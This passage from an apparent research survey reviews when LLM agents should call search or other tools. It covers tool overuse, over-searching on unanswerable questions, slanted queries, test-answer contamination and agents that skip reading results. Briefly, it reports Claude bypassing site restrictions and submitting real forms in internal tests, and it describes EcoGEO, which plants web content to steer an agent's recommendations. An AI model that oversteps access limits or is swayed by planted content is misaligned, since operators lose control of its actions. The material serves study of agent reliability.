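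Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting helped on some easy tasks, but it caused both Llama models to describe a tool call without making it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the one-step tasks fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. These are older models, but a harness that asks for a plan before the search, as the design in the previous section does, needs its check that a search followed.

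### Reading the need for a tool from inside the model

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Sun and colleagues recorded these states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They labelled each of 900 training tasks by whether the model failed it without a tool, then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden states.

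On new tasks, the probe's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across models (guessing would score 0.5). It also worked on the Llama models, even though their ability to call tools collapsed when they reasoned about the decision in words.

Sun and colleagues then used the probe to steer the model, a method they call Probe and Prefill. If the probe's score falls below a threshold, the software starts the model's reply with a statement that the model can solve the task directly. Otherwise, the reply starts with a statement that it needs a tool. The model writes the rest of the reply and can still go against the suggestion. With the threshold at 0.5, the method cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points. The Sparse prompt cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

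Individual models varied widely around the average loss. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2, while the Qwen models ranged from a gain of 0.1 to a loss of 4.0.

The tasks in When2Tool may also make it unusually easy to detect when a tool is needed. Hard tasks contain very large numbers or invented names, and the probe could be picking up these surface features. Sun and colleagues tested a probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. It did somewhat worse at a similar number of calls, but they acknowledge that the probe could still be relying on surface features. On the six public question sets, where the questions look more alike, a probe trained on each set scored between 0.64 and 0.84.

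The need estimator that Wu and colleagues trained on hidden states did about as well on the 500 names, with values from 0.55 to 0.80. With it, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.76, the same as with compulsory search, while searching for 72% of the names. When searches were capped at 40% of the names, the estimator matched or beat the model's own choices for all six open models. But on the questions based on user requests, GPT-OSS-120B scored lower with the estimator (0.50) than when it chose for itself (0.57).

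Wu and colleagues also tried to predict utility, which is what a builder wants to know. These estimators were less accurate, with scores between 0.56 and 0.69 on the names, and adding a description of the tool did not consistently improve them. Need depends only on the model and the question, but utility also depends on what the search returns and how the model uses it. In the Sky Blue example, the model's hidden state could not have shown that Google would return football clubs.

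Both methods require access to hidden states, which closed models such as GPT-5.5 do not expose. Probe and Prefill also has to write the start of the model's reply, which Anthropic's strongest models do not support.

### Why free choice goes wrong

A model that decides for itself whether to search skips some searches that would help and makes some that don't. In one of the repeat runs of GPT-OSS-120B with Perplexity's search service, searching would have moved 173 of the 500 answers up a band, but the model searched for only 79 of those. It also made 65 searches that brought no such improvement.

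Researchers have paid most attention to unnecessary tool calls. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gave an early definition of the tool overuse rate as the share of all questions on which a model calls a tool even though it can answer without one. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was above 50% on a standard set of school mathematics problems.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, looked for the causes of tool overuse, using mathematics problems and a tool that runs Python code. They asked models each question 1,024 times without the tool to measure how reliably they could answer it. A model with an accurate estimate of its own ability would call the tool less as this reliability rose, but the researchers found no consistent relationship. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per question on those it answered correctly more than 90% of the time without the tool. On questions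 it almost always got wrong, it often made no call, perhaps because it was confident in its wrong answer.

Part of the problem comes from training. When developers train models to use tools, many reward only a correct final answer. An extra call then carries no penalty, so training encourages it even if it has only a tiny chance of helping. As Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way, its average number of tool-call rounds per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. They then trained it further with a small penalty for each call. On three test sets, it made two thirds fewer calls than the model trained without a penalty, and its accuracy was about one point lower. A 32-billion-parameter model made 61% fewer calls and became slightly more accurate.

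The wording of a prompt affects whether a model calls a tool, for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* traces the effect of execution verbs such as "write" and analytic verbs such as "discuss" inside Qwen3-8B. An agent's prompt usually includes a template that shows how to format a tool call. With the template alone, the model called a tool almost every time, whatever the request. Once tool descriptions were added, the average probability of a call depended on the request's wording, at 85% for neutral requests and 0.4% for analytic ones.

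To find where this happens, the researchers took pairs of coding prompts that differed only in the verb and averaged the difference between the hidden states that the two versions produced at one layer. They call this average the tool-call vector. Adding it to the model's hidden state made the model call a tool on prompts where it otherwise would not, and subtracting it prevented calls. The model calls a tool by default, and analytic verbs appear to push the state in the opposite direction.

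The coding pairs exaggerate the effect of a verb, because the researchers kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision. The vector had a weaker effect in more natural settings. In long simulated customer-service conversations, subtracting it stopped 37% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced a call on 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text.

These findings help explain how a model can carry information about whether it needs a tool and still choose badly. The format template and training that rewards only correct answers both push it towards a call, while analytic wording pushes it away. None of these influences depends on whether the model knows the answer.

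### A blunt rule or a poor chooser

Mandatory calling is justified if it does better than the model's own choices about when to call, even if some calls aren't useful. In Wu and colleagues' three search tests, always calling matched or beat free choice in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and test. Many of those results are ties in which the model searched nearly every time even when it had a choice. On the short factual questions, five of the seven models chose to search every time. Mandatory calling is most valuable for a model that seldom searches, like Mistral on the 500 names, or one whose prompt discourages searching.

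An agent with a good rule for when to call a tool would be more accurate than one that always or never calls it. But the rule would have to predict whether a call would help, which existing estimators do poorly, and the estimators that predict whether a call is needed don't work on closed models. Requiring a call every time avoids both problems.

Mandatory search shouldn't be a universal default, because it lowered scores substantially in two of the three exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.57 on the questions based on user requests when search was optional and 0.45 when it was mandatory. GPT-5.5 scored 0.66 on the short factual questions with optional search and 0.57 with mandatory search. In the third exception, Llama's score fell by only 0.01.

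Results with a calculator were more extreme in both directions. Requiring the calculator raised accuracy for four of the open models from 11% or less to at least 95% when the task was to square a number of up to 40 digits. But on word problems with large numbers, it lowered accuracy for six of the seven models compared with having no tool, and Mistral fell from 52% to 28%. The models must have entered the wrong expression or misused the result. They also had to write the expression before working through the problem, so part of the loss may resemble the one Fan measured when a forced function call left no room for reasoning.

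Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in six leading commercial models that were free to use Python. On school mathematics problems the models could usually solve alone, access to Python lowered average accuracy from 93% to 86%. On problems they usually failed, it raised accuracy from 16% to 46%. The researchers sorted the problems by the models' earlier scores, so chance will have made both changes look larger than they are. Even so, requiring a call clearly makes more sense for hard problems than for easy ones.

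The rule also has to justify its cost. Zeng and colleagues express this as a condition for a single question. A call is worth making only if:

P(right with the tool) − P(right from memory) > (λ/R) · (C_tool − C_memory)

Here R is the value of a right answer, C_tool and C_memory are the costs of answering with and without the tool, and λ is the weight the builder gives to cost. For a rule that applies to every question, the average of the left-hand side has to exceed the average of the right. When answers are either right or wrong, the left-hand average is n·r − (1 − n)·d from the break-even calculation, so including the cost of calls raises the break-even point.

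On the 500 names, GPT-OSS-120B chose to search about 150 times, which raised its total score by about 55 points, where one point is equivalent to a wholly false paragraph becoming wholly true. Compulsory calling added 350 searches and about 20 more points. That is fewer than three searches per point for those the model chose, and more than 17 for the additional ones. If a search cost four cents, each additional point would cost about 70 cents. That may be cheap for a verdict that will help to train another model, but expensive for a casual question to a chatbot. Every search also adds a delay, and the builder has to pay for the model to process the results.

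A builder can find out whether requiring the tool improves accuracy on a particular task by having the agent answer a few hundred questions with known answers, once with the tool and once without. Requiring it helps if the tool fixes more answers than it breaks. To judge whether the difference between those two counts could be due to chance, the builder can compare it with the square root of their total. On the 314 short questions, search fixed about 35 of GPT-5.5's answers and broke about 60. The difference is 25 and the square root of 95 is just under 10, so a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred trials. The trial should include some questions that have no answer, because search can do particular harm there. For a judge, a version that searches only when its confidence is low is also worth testing.

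## Poor evidence, slanted queries and questions that have no answer

A search engine returns results even when a question has no answer. A model that must search before it replies may answer from pages on related subjects when it should have abstained. Even if an answer exists, the model may write a query that favours the answer it would have given without searching, or the results may be wrong.

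### Questions that no search can answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple and Duke University built OverSearchQA to test this problem (*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, 2026). Half of its 1,188 questions are unanswerable. Of these, 146 ask about something nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and 192 rest on a false premise, such as that tigers lay eggs. The other 256 leave out essential information. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state.

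The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones, such as how many cubs a tiger has, of similar length and subject, so a model can't do well just by noticing that one group is longer or covers stranger topics.

Nine models took the test with and without a search tool, which returned three short passages from a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. They could search up to ten times per question but didn't have to, so the results show the effect of having search available. The table gives percentages without search, then with it. Its last column measures cost, as explained below.

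| Model | Right answers | Correct abstentions | Tokens Per Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5 → 71.7 | 53.5 → 47.6 | 176 → 828 |
| o4-mini | 62.5 → 73.2 | 52.3 → 49.2 | 722 → 1,020 |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2 → 72.5 | 50.0 → 50.5 | 221 → 657 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 60.7 → 72.1 | 52.8 → 52.5 | 281 → 812 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 62.2 → 72.8 | 53.3 → 51.2 | 1,118 → 1,292 |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0 → 54.2 | 60.8 → 27.5 | 133 → 462 |
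| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3 → 64.2 | 53.5 → 49.1 | 241 → 735 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 → 71.3 | 52.0 → 48.5 | 291 → 751 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 56.1 → 67.5 | 54.1 → 53.2 | 253 → 330 |
| Average | 55.5 → 68.8 | 54.7 → 47.7 | 382 → 765 |

Xie and colleagues describe the average changes in relative terms, as a 24.0% gain in answer accuracy and a 12.8% loss in abstention. In percentage points, right answers rose by 13.3 and correct abstentions fell by 7.0.

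One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the average fall in abstention. The other eight went from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, while their right answers rose from 58.0% to 70.7%. Several of the large models barely moved, and with 594 unanswerable questions, a change of two or three points in one model could easily be chance. (The printed average of 54.7 also looks slightly too high, since the nine figures above it average 53.6.)

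Search sometimes led models to answer questions they should have declined. Asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini replied without search that dragons are mythical. With search, it named two lizards called water dragons and explained that they eat small rodents, although the question was about what the rat eats. Asked who was playing when the shooting started, Llama-3.2-3B without search asked which shooting the user meant. After one search, it settled on a 2004 attack at a nightclub in Ohio. Questions with missing context were the hardest for every model. On average, the models abstained on 27.7% of them without search and 22.0% with it.

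### The price of a correct response

Tokens Per Correctness (TPC) is the total cost of a model's responses divided by the number of correct ones:

TPC = Σ Cost(q) / Σ Correct(q)

Cost(q) = g + 0.25·x + 500·s

For each question q, g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads, including search results, and s is the number of searches. Correct(q) is 1 if the model correctly answers an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers one question correctly and invents an answer to another that is unanswerable. For each question, it searches once, reads 1,200 tokens and writes 200. Each question adds 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000 to the total, and only one response is correct, so the model's TPC is 2,000.

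The weight on searches looks too low. Xie and colleagues derive it from a price of half a cent per search and GPT-4o-mini's price of 60 cents per million output tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. A weight of 500 would suit a model priced at $10 per million output tokens. Even with the low weight, access to search doubled the average TPC.

Most of the benefit came from the first few searches. In a separate run, the researchers gave o4-mini its built-in search tool and varied the maximum number of searches. Overall accuracy, the average of the answer and abstention scores, was 57.4% with no search, 59.9% with a limit of one and 60.9% with a limit of three. Raising the limit from three to 19 lowered accuracy to 60.1% and almost doubled the cost of each correct response. Correct abstentions fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with a limit of 19.

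### When a search reveals the gap

A search can also show a model that it lacks an answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked 27 models 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could retrieve wiki pages only as they stood on 31 March 2025, but 300 of the questions came from pages created later.

One of the 300 questions is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer is 4. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B gave a made-up figure of 8. Gemma 4 31B received five passages and replied that it couldn't answer because they covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Qwen3 32B also received passages, but answered that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this "premise denial" and count it as a failure, because an item missing from an old wiki may still exist.

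They ran 13 of the models both with and without thinking, which made 40 combinations. The averages are percentages:

| | No retrieval | One retrieval | Up to two further retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstentions | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Answer accuracy | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

The harness retrieved passages for every question, much like a compulsory search before the first turn. This improved abstention significantly in 38 of the 40 combinations. When the models could then request more passages, abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40, and accuracy hardly changed. For example, GPT-OSS-120B correctly abstained on a question about the Sulfur Cube after one retrieval, but after further retrieval it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

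The first retrieval helped here, whereas access to search did slight harm in OverSearchQA, probably because the questions differ. A model can often tell from the wording of an OverSearchQA question that it has no answer, so search can only distract it. Nothing in the wording of the copper armour question looks wrong, so the model needs the list of other materials to see what is missing.

In both studies, further searching reduced abstention. That supports requiring one search and limiting the rest, at least where some questions may have no answer. However, Thakur and colleagues can't separate the effect of extra searches from that of extra text. In their prompt for further retrieval, they also asked whether the passages were sufficient to answer, which may itself have discouraged abstaining. Better models may not solve the problem, since newer and larger models were no more likely to abstain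 correctly.

Changing the prompt helps more. When Xie and colleagues told six models that a question might be unanswerable and that "I don't know" was acceptable, correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%. Right answers fell by only 1.5 points, and TPC fell by about a quarter. Adding five worked examples raised correct abstentions to 63.4%.

### What the results contain

Xie and colleagues also gave the same six models different collections to search. The noisy collection, C5, is a large set of web pages with Wikipedia removed.

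| Source | Right answers | Correct abstentions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1 | 47.9 | 900 |
| C5 | 70.1 | 50.1 | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3 | 46.5 | 902 |

Noise raised the cost far more than it lowered accuracy. In C5, the models searched repeatedly, and each correct answer cost 3.6 times as much as with current Wikipedia. They still answered many more questions correctly than they did without search, when the six models' accuracy averaged 59.8%.

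The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label the documents that the models had retrieved for the unanswerable questions. A document counted as negative evidence if it suggested that the question was flawed or had no answer, and as positive otherwise. The six models abstained on 89% to 99% of questions when every document was negative, and on 16% to 20% when none was.

That contrast probably exaggerates the effect of the documents. Questions that turn up only negative evidence, such as those about famous unsolved problems, may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable, and the positive group includes documents that are merely irrelevant. In a more direct test, the researchers added ten artificial negative documents per question to the collection, and abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest the new documents may have ranked too low to have much influence.

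Negative evidence is also scarce, making up 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions. Few people write a page to say that a fact is unknown. A builder therefore can't count on search results to signal when the model should stop.

### Earlier turns affect later ones

If a rule requires a search at every turn, results and answers pile up in the conversation. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini in conversations of one to nine turns, using the same set of final questions throughout. When all the earlier questions had answers, the model became less likely to abstain on a final question that had none. Mixing answerable and unanswerable earlier questions also reduced abstention, while asking only unanswerable ones kept it steady or raised it slightly. Longer conversations cost more per correct response in every case.

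This matters for a judge that works through a batch of answers in one conversation. If most of the questions are answerable, the judge may start finding definite answers even for those that aren't. The experiment doesn't show whether the earlier searches caused the change or the earlier answers alone would have. Either way, the remedy is to start a new conversation for each answer, as the harness sketched earlier does.

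Failed searches can also affect what an agent does next. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents a history of ten search steps that led nowhere, then let them continue. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a line of search that could reach the answer than they were after an equally long history of neutral searches. For seven of them, the drop was between 4 and 17 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of trials after the neutral searches and in 23.5% after the failed ones.

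### Queries that favour an answer

A judge always starts with a possible answer, the one it is reviewing. In the lighthouse example, it could search for "Kestrel Point lighthouse first lit" or for "Kestrel Point lighthouse 1887". The second query is more likely to return pages that contain 1887, whether or not the date is right.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studthe way models choose evidence, using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, and proposes other triples to find out whether they fit too. A player who suspects that the numbers must rise by two might try 8, 10, 12. That triple fits, but it would also fit if the rule were any three increasing numbers, which it is. Trying 3, 7, 50 would reveal the mistake, because those numbers fit the rule without rising by two.

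All eleven model configurations proposed more triples that fit their current guess than triples that contradicted it. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B tried to contradict its guess in only about one test in eight. Configurations that did so more often also found the rule more often. Prompts borrowed from human psychology helped, including one that told the model to pick a property of its last triple and construct a triple with the opposite property. The main reported improvement in rule discovery, from 42% to 56%, matches the average for the six thinking configurations. Results for the other five were mixed.

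The game involves no documents, and testing a guess with an example that fits it isn't always a mistake. If the real rule is narrower than the guess, such an example can fail and expose the error. Xiao and Yu studied the same tendency in search, using small invented worlds so that no model could already know the answers. In one, the agent had to find the author of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents from the period named the right person, and three later ones named someone else. In some trials, the user suggested the wrong candidate by adding "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

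This sentence lowered accuracy by at least 15 points in six of the nine models with usable results. The table shows those six, with all figures given as changes in percentage points. "Found" refers to trials in which the agent's searches returned at least one document naming the right person, and "opened" to trials in which the agent opened such a document. The last two columns show what changed when the researchers kept the wrong suggestion but told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis.

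| Model | Accuracy | Found | Opened | Opened, with instruction | Accuracy, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | +7.0 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | not tested | not tested |

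The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

For the two GPT models, the problem started with the query. When the user suggested a name, Luna included it in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nobody. The share of its result pages where most relevant documents favoured the wrong person rose from 40% to 84%. Part of this rise occurred because the search tool matched keywords, so a query containing a name returned documents containing it. Qwen3-Next usually still found the opposing documents but opened them less often.

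The instruction worked well for these three models because they had been missing the opposing evidence. MiniMax had already opened it in most trials, and in 45% of those trials it still named the wrong person in its final answer. Opening more documents could do little to fix that, and its accuracy fell. GLM-5 opened nearly the same documents as before but became much more accurate, so the instruction must have changed how it used the evidence. Opening more opposing evidence therefore helps when a model has failed to find or open it, but may not help when the model has read it and drawn the wrong conclusion.

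A judge's harness could avoid some of this by having the model write its first query from the question, before it sees the answer under review. Xiao and Yu didn't test this, but when no name was suggested, Luna's searches favoured the two candidates about equally often.

The order of results matters too. In another test, Xiao and Yu put one document supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong answer on the first page of results, and swapped their positions. Nine of ten models gave the wrong answer clearly more often when the document supporting it came first, by 8 to 66 points. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, only one model showed a clear effect. The agents could make only three tool calls, so allowing more might reduce the problem.

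### Wrong results that overturn right answers

A tool can also return something false, and the model may replace its own correct answer with it. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-30B for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The model was answering questions about images, using tools for tasks such as reading text and detecting objects. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The remaining calls did not change whether the answer was right.

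A sample of these calls included 309 in which the tool's output was wrong and the model had been right beforehand. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). That figure is rough because another model judged whether each output was wrong, and two rounds of this labelling disagreed on 35% of the sample. Some of the 43 switches might have followed a correct output.

In a controlled test, researchers showed the model a picture of an object with either an accurate detector report or a false one saying that the detector had found no such object. The model gave a probability of 0.99 that the object was visible when the report was accurate, but 0.14 when it was false. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted what it saw raised the second figure only to 0.46.

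These were visual tasks, so the rates may not carry over to web search. A model can check a detector's report against the picture, but it can check a web page only against its memory. Accepting the page is often right, for example when the model's knowledge is out of date, so a false page is harder to reject. Liu and colleagues use a small classifier to block calls that are unlikely to help, which cut calls from 2.7 to about 1 per question without lowering average accuracy. When the first call is mandatory, a classifier can't block it, so the quality of the source matters more.

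### Live web or fixed corpus

The main advantage of live search is that it can find recent information. A judge with an old corpus would be in the same position as the models asked about copper horse armour. The benefit is small for questions that don't depend on recent events. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, live search produced 0.9 points more right answers than the 2025 copy of Wikipedia, but 3.7 points fewer correct abstentions.

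On the live web, anyone can publish a page for an agent to find. Xiao and Yu describe EcoGEO, a method that coordinates search entries and linked pages to influence which products an agent recommends. A company could use the same approach to influence a judge that checks claims about its products. A fixed, vetted corpus prevents this, but its errors remain until someone corrects them.

Live search causes a different problem when the questions come from a public test, because the answers may be online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks in six sets of medical questions. The agent Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved both the question and its answer for almost a quarter of one set, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. On another set, MedQA, its accuracy rose from 8% to 90% immediately after it retrieved a leaked answer.

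The effect on overall scores was smaller. The researchers estimated that scores were inflated by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. This appears to be the gap between the agent's score of 24.8% on all the questions and its 20.8% on those where the search returned no links to sites that typically host test material. Only three of the 149 questions had leaked answers, so leaks can explain at most two percentage points of the gap. The rest may be because the questions left out of the lower score were easier.

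Limiting an agent to trusted sources doesn't always prevent leaks of test answers. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, did so for none. But on a test whose questions come from PubMed articles, Valyu's leakage rate was 78%.

*Glasseek* (2026) uses web-page filters and restricted file permissions to limit leaks in tests of search agents. It also reports that GPT-5.5 can directly answer up to 28% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test meant to require long web searches. A strong model may therefore guess an answer first and search only to confirm it. It could then slant its queries toward that guess, just as it could toward an answer suggested by a user.

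An agent's actions on the web also carry risks. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, after Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions.

A fixed corpus is usually better than the live web for measuring how well a judge works, provided the answer key isn't in it. Every model searches the same documents, and a researcher can repeat a case or alter one page and compare the verdicts. Someone who needs current information can get much of this benefit by searching the live web once and saving every page the agent receives. If the judge proves wrong, the saved pages will show whether it received bad evidence or misread good evidence.

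## Whether the agent reads and uses what it retrieved

Good search results improve a verdict only if the agent opens and uses them. A log can record that a search returned a page and, if opening a page is a separate call, that the agent opened it. Testing whether the verdict relies on the page requires running the agent again with different evidence.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes one way to test whether an agent used a document. The researchers delete one of the ten documents that a search returned, replay the agent from that step, and attribute any change to the document's absence. They repeat this for every document at every search step. Another method replaces a fact in the document with a false one, which helps when other documents contain the same fact and deleting one document would make no difference.

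With both methods, one changed answer proves little, because a model can give different answers to identical inputs. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the agent ignored the document either, because the agent may have read it without relying on it. In the lighthouse example, a judge could read that the lamp was first lit in 1889, decide that the page is mistaken, and keep its verdict of 1887.

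### Searching without reading

*Before Reasoning Can Fail* measures how often agents search and then answer without opening any of the results. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini one tool that searched and returned short extracts from five passages, and another that opened a passage in full. They tested it on 1,000 questions from each of three public datasets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Answering these questions usually requires facts from more than one passage.

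The prompt told the model to open at least one passage before answering, unless an extract contained the exact answer. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5-mini still answered without opening any passages on 21.8% of questions in HotpotQA, 26.4% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 65.5% in MuSiQue. An API setting that forces a search would have prevented very few of these cases, because the agents had nearly always searched.

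READ-GATE is a harness rule that rejects the model's final answer if the model hasn't opened a passage. The harness then tells the model to open a promising passage before answering, and the model continues with the same tools and reasoning setting.

The researchers compared the gate with two alternatives. The first was a stricter prompt that dropped the exception for extracts and forbade any answer before a successful read. In the second, the harness detected the same attempts to answer too early, but responded by pasting the top-ranked passage into the conversation as though the user had sent it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the percentage of questions answered without opening a passage.

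| Condition | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 79.6 (21.8) | 64.4 (26.4) | 34.2 (65.5) |
| Stricter prompt | 79.6 (12.4) | 61.6 (20.7) | 37.4 (48.1) |
| Passage pasted in | 79.5 | 57.0 | 38.1 |
| READ-GATE | 82.8 (0.3) | 69.7 (0.3) | 43.6 (3.8) |

The gate raised accuracy by 3.2, 5.3 and 9.4 points. Nearly all the gain came from questions on which the model would otherwise have read nothing. On those questions, forced reading raised accuracy from 58% to 73% on HotpotQA, from 42% to 62% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 22.5% to 37.4% on MuSiQue. The stricter prompt reduced skipping but improved accuracy only on MuSiQue.

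Pasting in the passage worked much less well than making the model open it, partly because the model sometimes treated the pasted text as a remark from the user. On HotpotQA, the agent got 53 questions right with the gate and wrong with the pasted passage. In 21 of these, its final reply was conversational, such as thanking the user for the extra context and asking whether to reconsider, and it never committed to an answer. In a follow-up on 500 MuSiQue questions, the researchers disguised the passage as the result of a read call that the model hadn't made. Accuracy was 40.0%, compared with 34.8% with no intervention and 43.0% with the gate. The three-point gap between the disguised passage and the gate may come from the model choosing and making the call itself, but it is too small for the experiment to settle this.

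On MuSiQue, the gate raised the average number of steps per question from 2.9 to 5.0 and the amount of retrieved text by almost half. It also doesn't help a model that already reads reliably. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-5-mini scored 90.8%, 88.8% and 67.1% on the three sets without any gate. When the researchers added the gate for 100 questions from each set, accuracy stayed at 95% on the HotpotQA sample, fell from 90% to 83% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and fell from 74% to 70% on MuSiQue, though the last difference could be chance. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the gate turned eight right answers into wrong ones, and in all eight the agent reached the limit of ten steps. A builder who adds such a gate should probably raise the step limit too.

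Letting a model think longer doesn't always make it read more. When the researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, the share of questions it answered without reading rose from 52% to 58% on HotpotQA, from 41% to 66% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and by 43 percentage points on MuSiQue. Gemini also gave 44 to 73 fewer correct answers per thousand, though on 2WikiMultiHopQA this was partly because thinking used up the response limit and cut answers short.

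These models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, and the questions all come from Wikipedia-style tests. In a smaller trial with Qwen2.5 models, the gate produced a statistically significant gain in only one of seven combinations of model and question set. But a builder can easily check whether an agent has this problem, without an answer key, by counting the logged answers that came after a search but no read.

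READ-GATE also accepts any single read, however little it contributes. The researchers used name matching to identify wrong answers that followed inadequate reading, and in 43% of those the agent had opened at least one passage. Among questions where the agent read something both with and without the gate, the gate did not measurably change how often the agent read relevant evidence and still answered wrongly.

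An agent can open a document and see only part of it. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) examined logs from coding agents whose tools cut long responses into chunks and let the agent ask for the next one, and found that the agents never did. If the harbour trust's page gave the date of the foundation stone near the top and the date of the first lighting in a later chunk, a judge that behaved this way would see only the wrong date, but its log would show that it had opened the right page.

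### Reading the wrong output

Many harnesses save long tool outputs to a file instead of pasting them into the conversation. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects accuracy. Their agents ran a geochemistry simulator to answer 158 multiple-choice questions, such as what the pH of a solution would be after a reaction. In one condition, the harness pasted the simulator's report into the conversation. In the other, the agent got a table of contents and could open the sections it wanted.

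With the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs. They usually answered from a second file they had asked the simulator to produce, which gave the same results to more digits. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751, the correct option, while the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read the second file, cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750. When a value in the second file could mislead the agent in this way, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option 26 times out of 35, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once out of 35. Sonnet skipped the report in only about a tenth of its runs.

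Because the simulator always gives the same output for the same input, the researchers could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulations and find out where each wrong answer arose. They measured three rates on the numerical questions:

- p, the share of runs in which the simulator produced the correct value;
- s, the share of those runs in which that value reached the agent;
- c, the share of those in which the agent then answered with it.

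Accuracy is then p·s·c plus the share of lucky or approximate answers that the agent gave without seeing the correct value. For GPT-5.2, p was 65% with the report pasted in and 63% with the table of contents, so the agent ran the simulator about equally well. But c fell from 95% to 82%, meaning that the agent more often failed to use the correct value after the tool had shown it.

In a more controlled test, the researchers took GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions, stopped each one after its first successful simulation, and continued it three times with the report pasted in and three times with the table of contents. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents. Across the full experiment, the table of contents lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 11.3 points but had no detectable effect on GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 was also skipping the report, but this didn't show in its final scores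 because it ran more successful simulations when given the table of contents.

An instruction that named the report as the authoritative source almost eliminated the skipping and raised c to about 99%. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.6%. An instruction to round correctly, which did not mention the report, had no consistent effect, so the agents evidently needed to be told which file to use more than how to round.

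The loss of accuracy depends on the answer options differing in the last digit, which is unusual. A judge could make a similar mistake if it checked a claim against its own notes on a page rather than the page itself. A harness that puts the text of an opened page directly into the conversation, like the one sketched earlier, at least lets the judge see the original.

### Acting before the evidence is in

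Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents gather the evidence for an action before they take it. It has 656 cases in six areas, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 cases the agent only has to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, while in the other 570 it has to investigate for itself. Some of these 570 call for one action, some for several that depend on one another, and some for none, though the agent must still complete the investigation that shows why.

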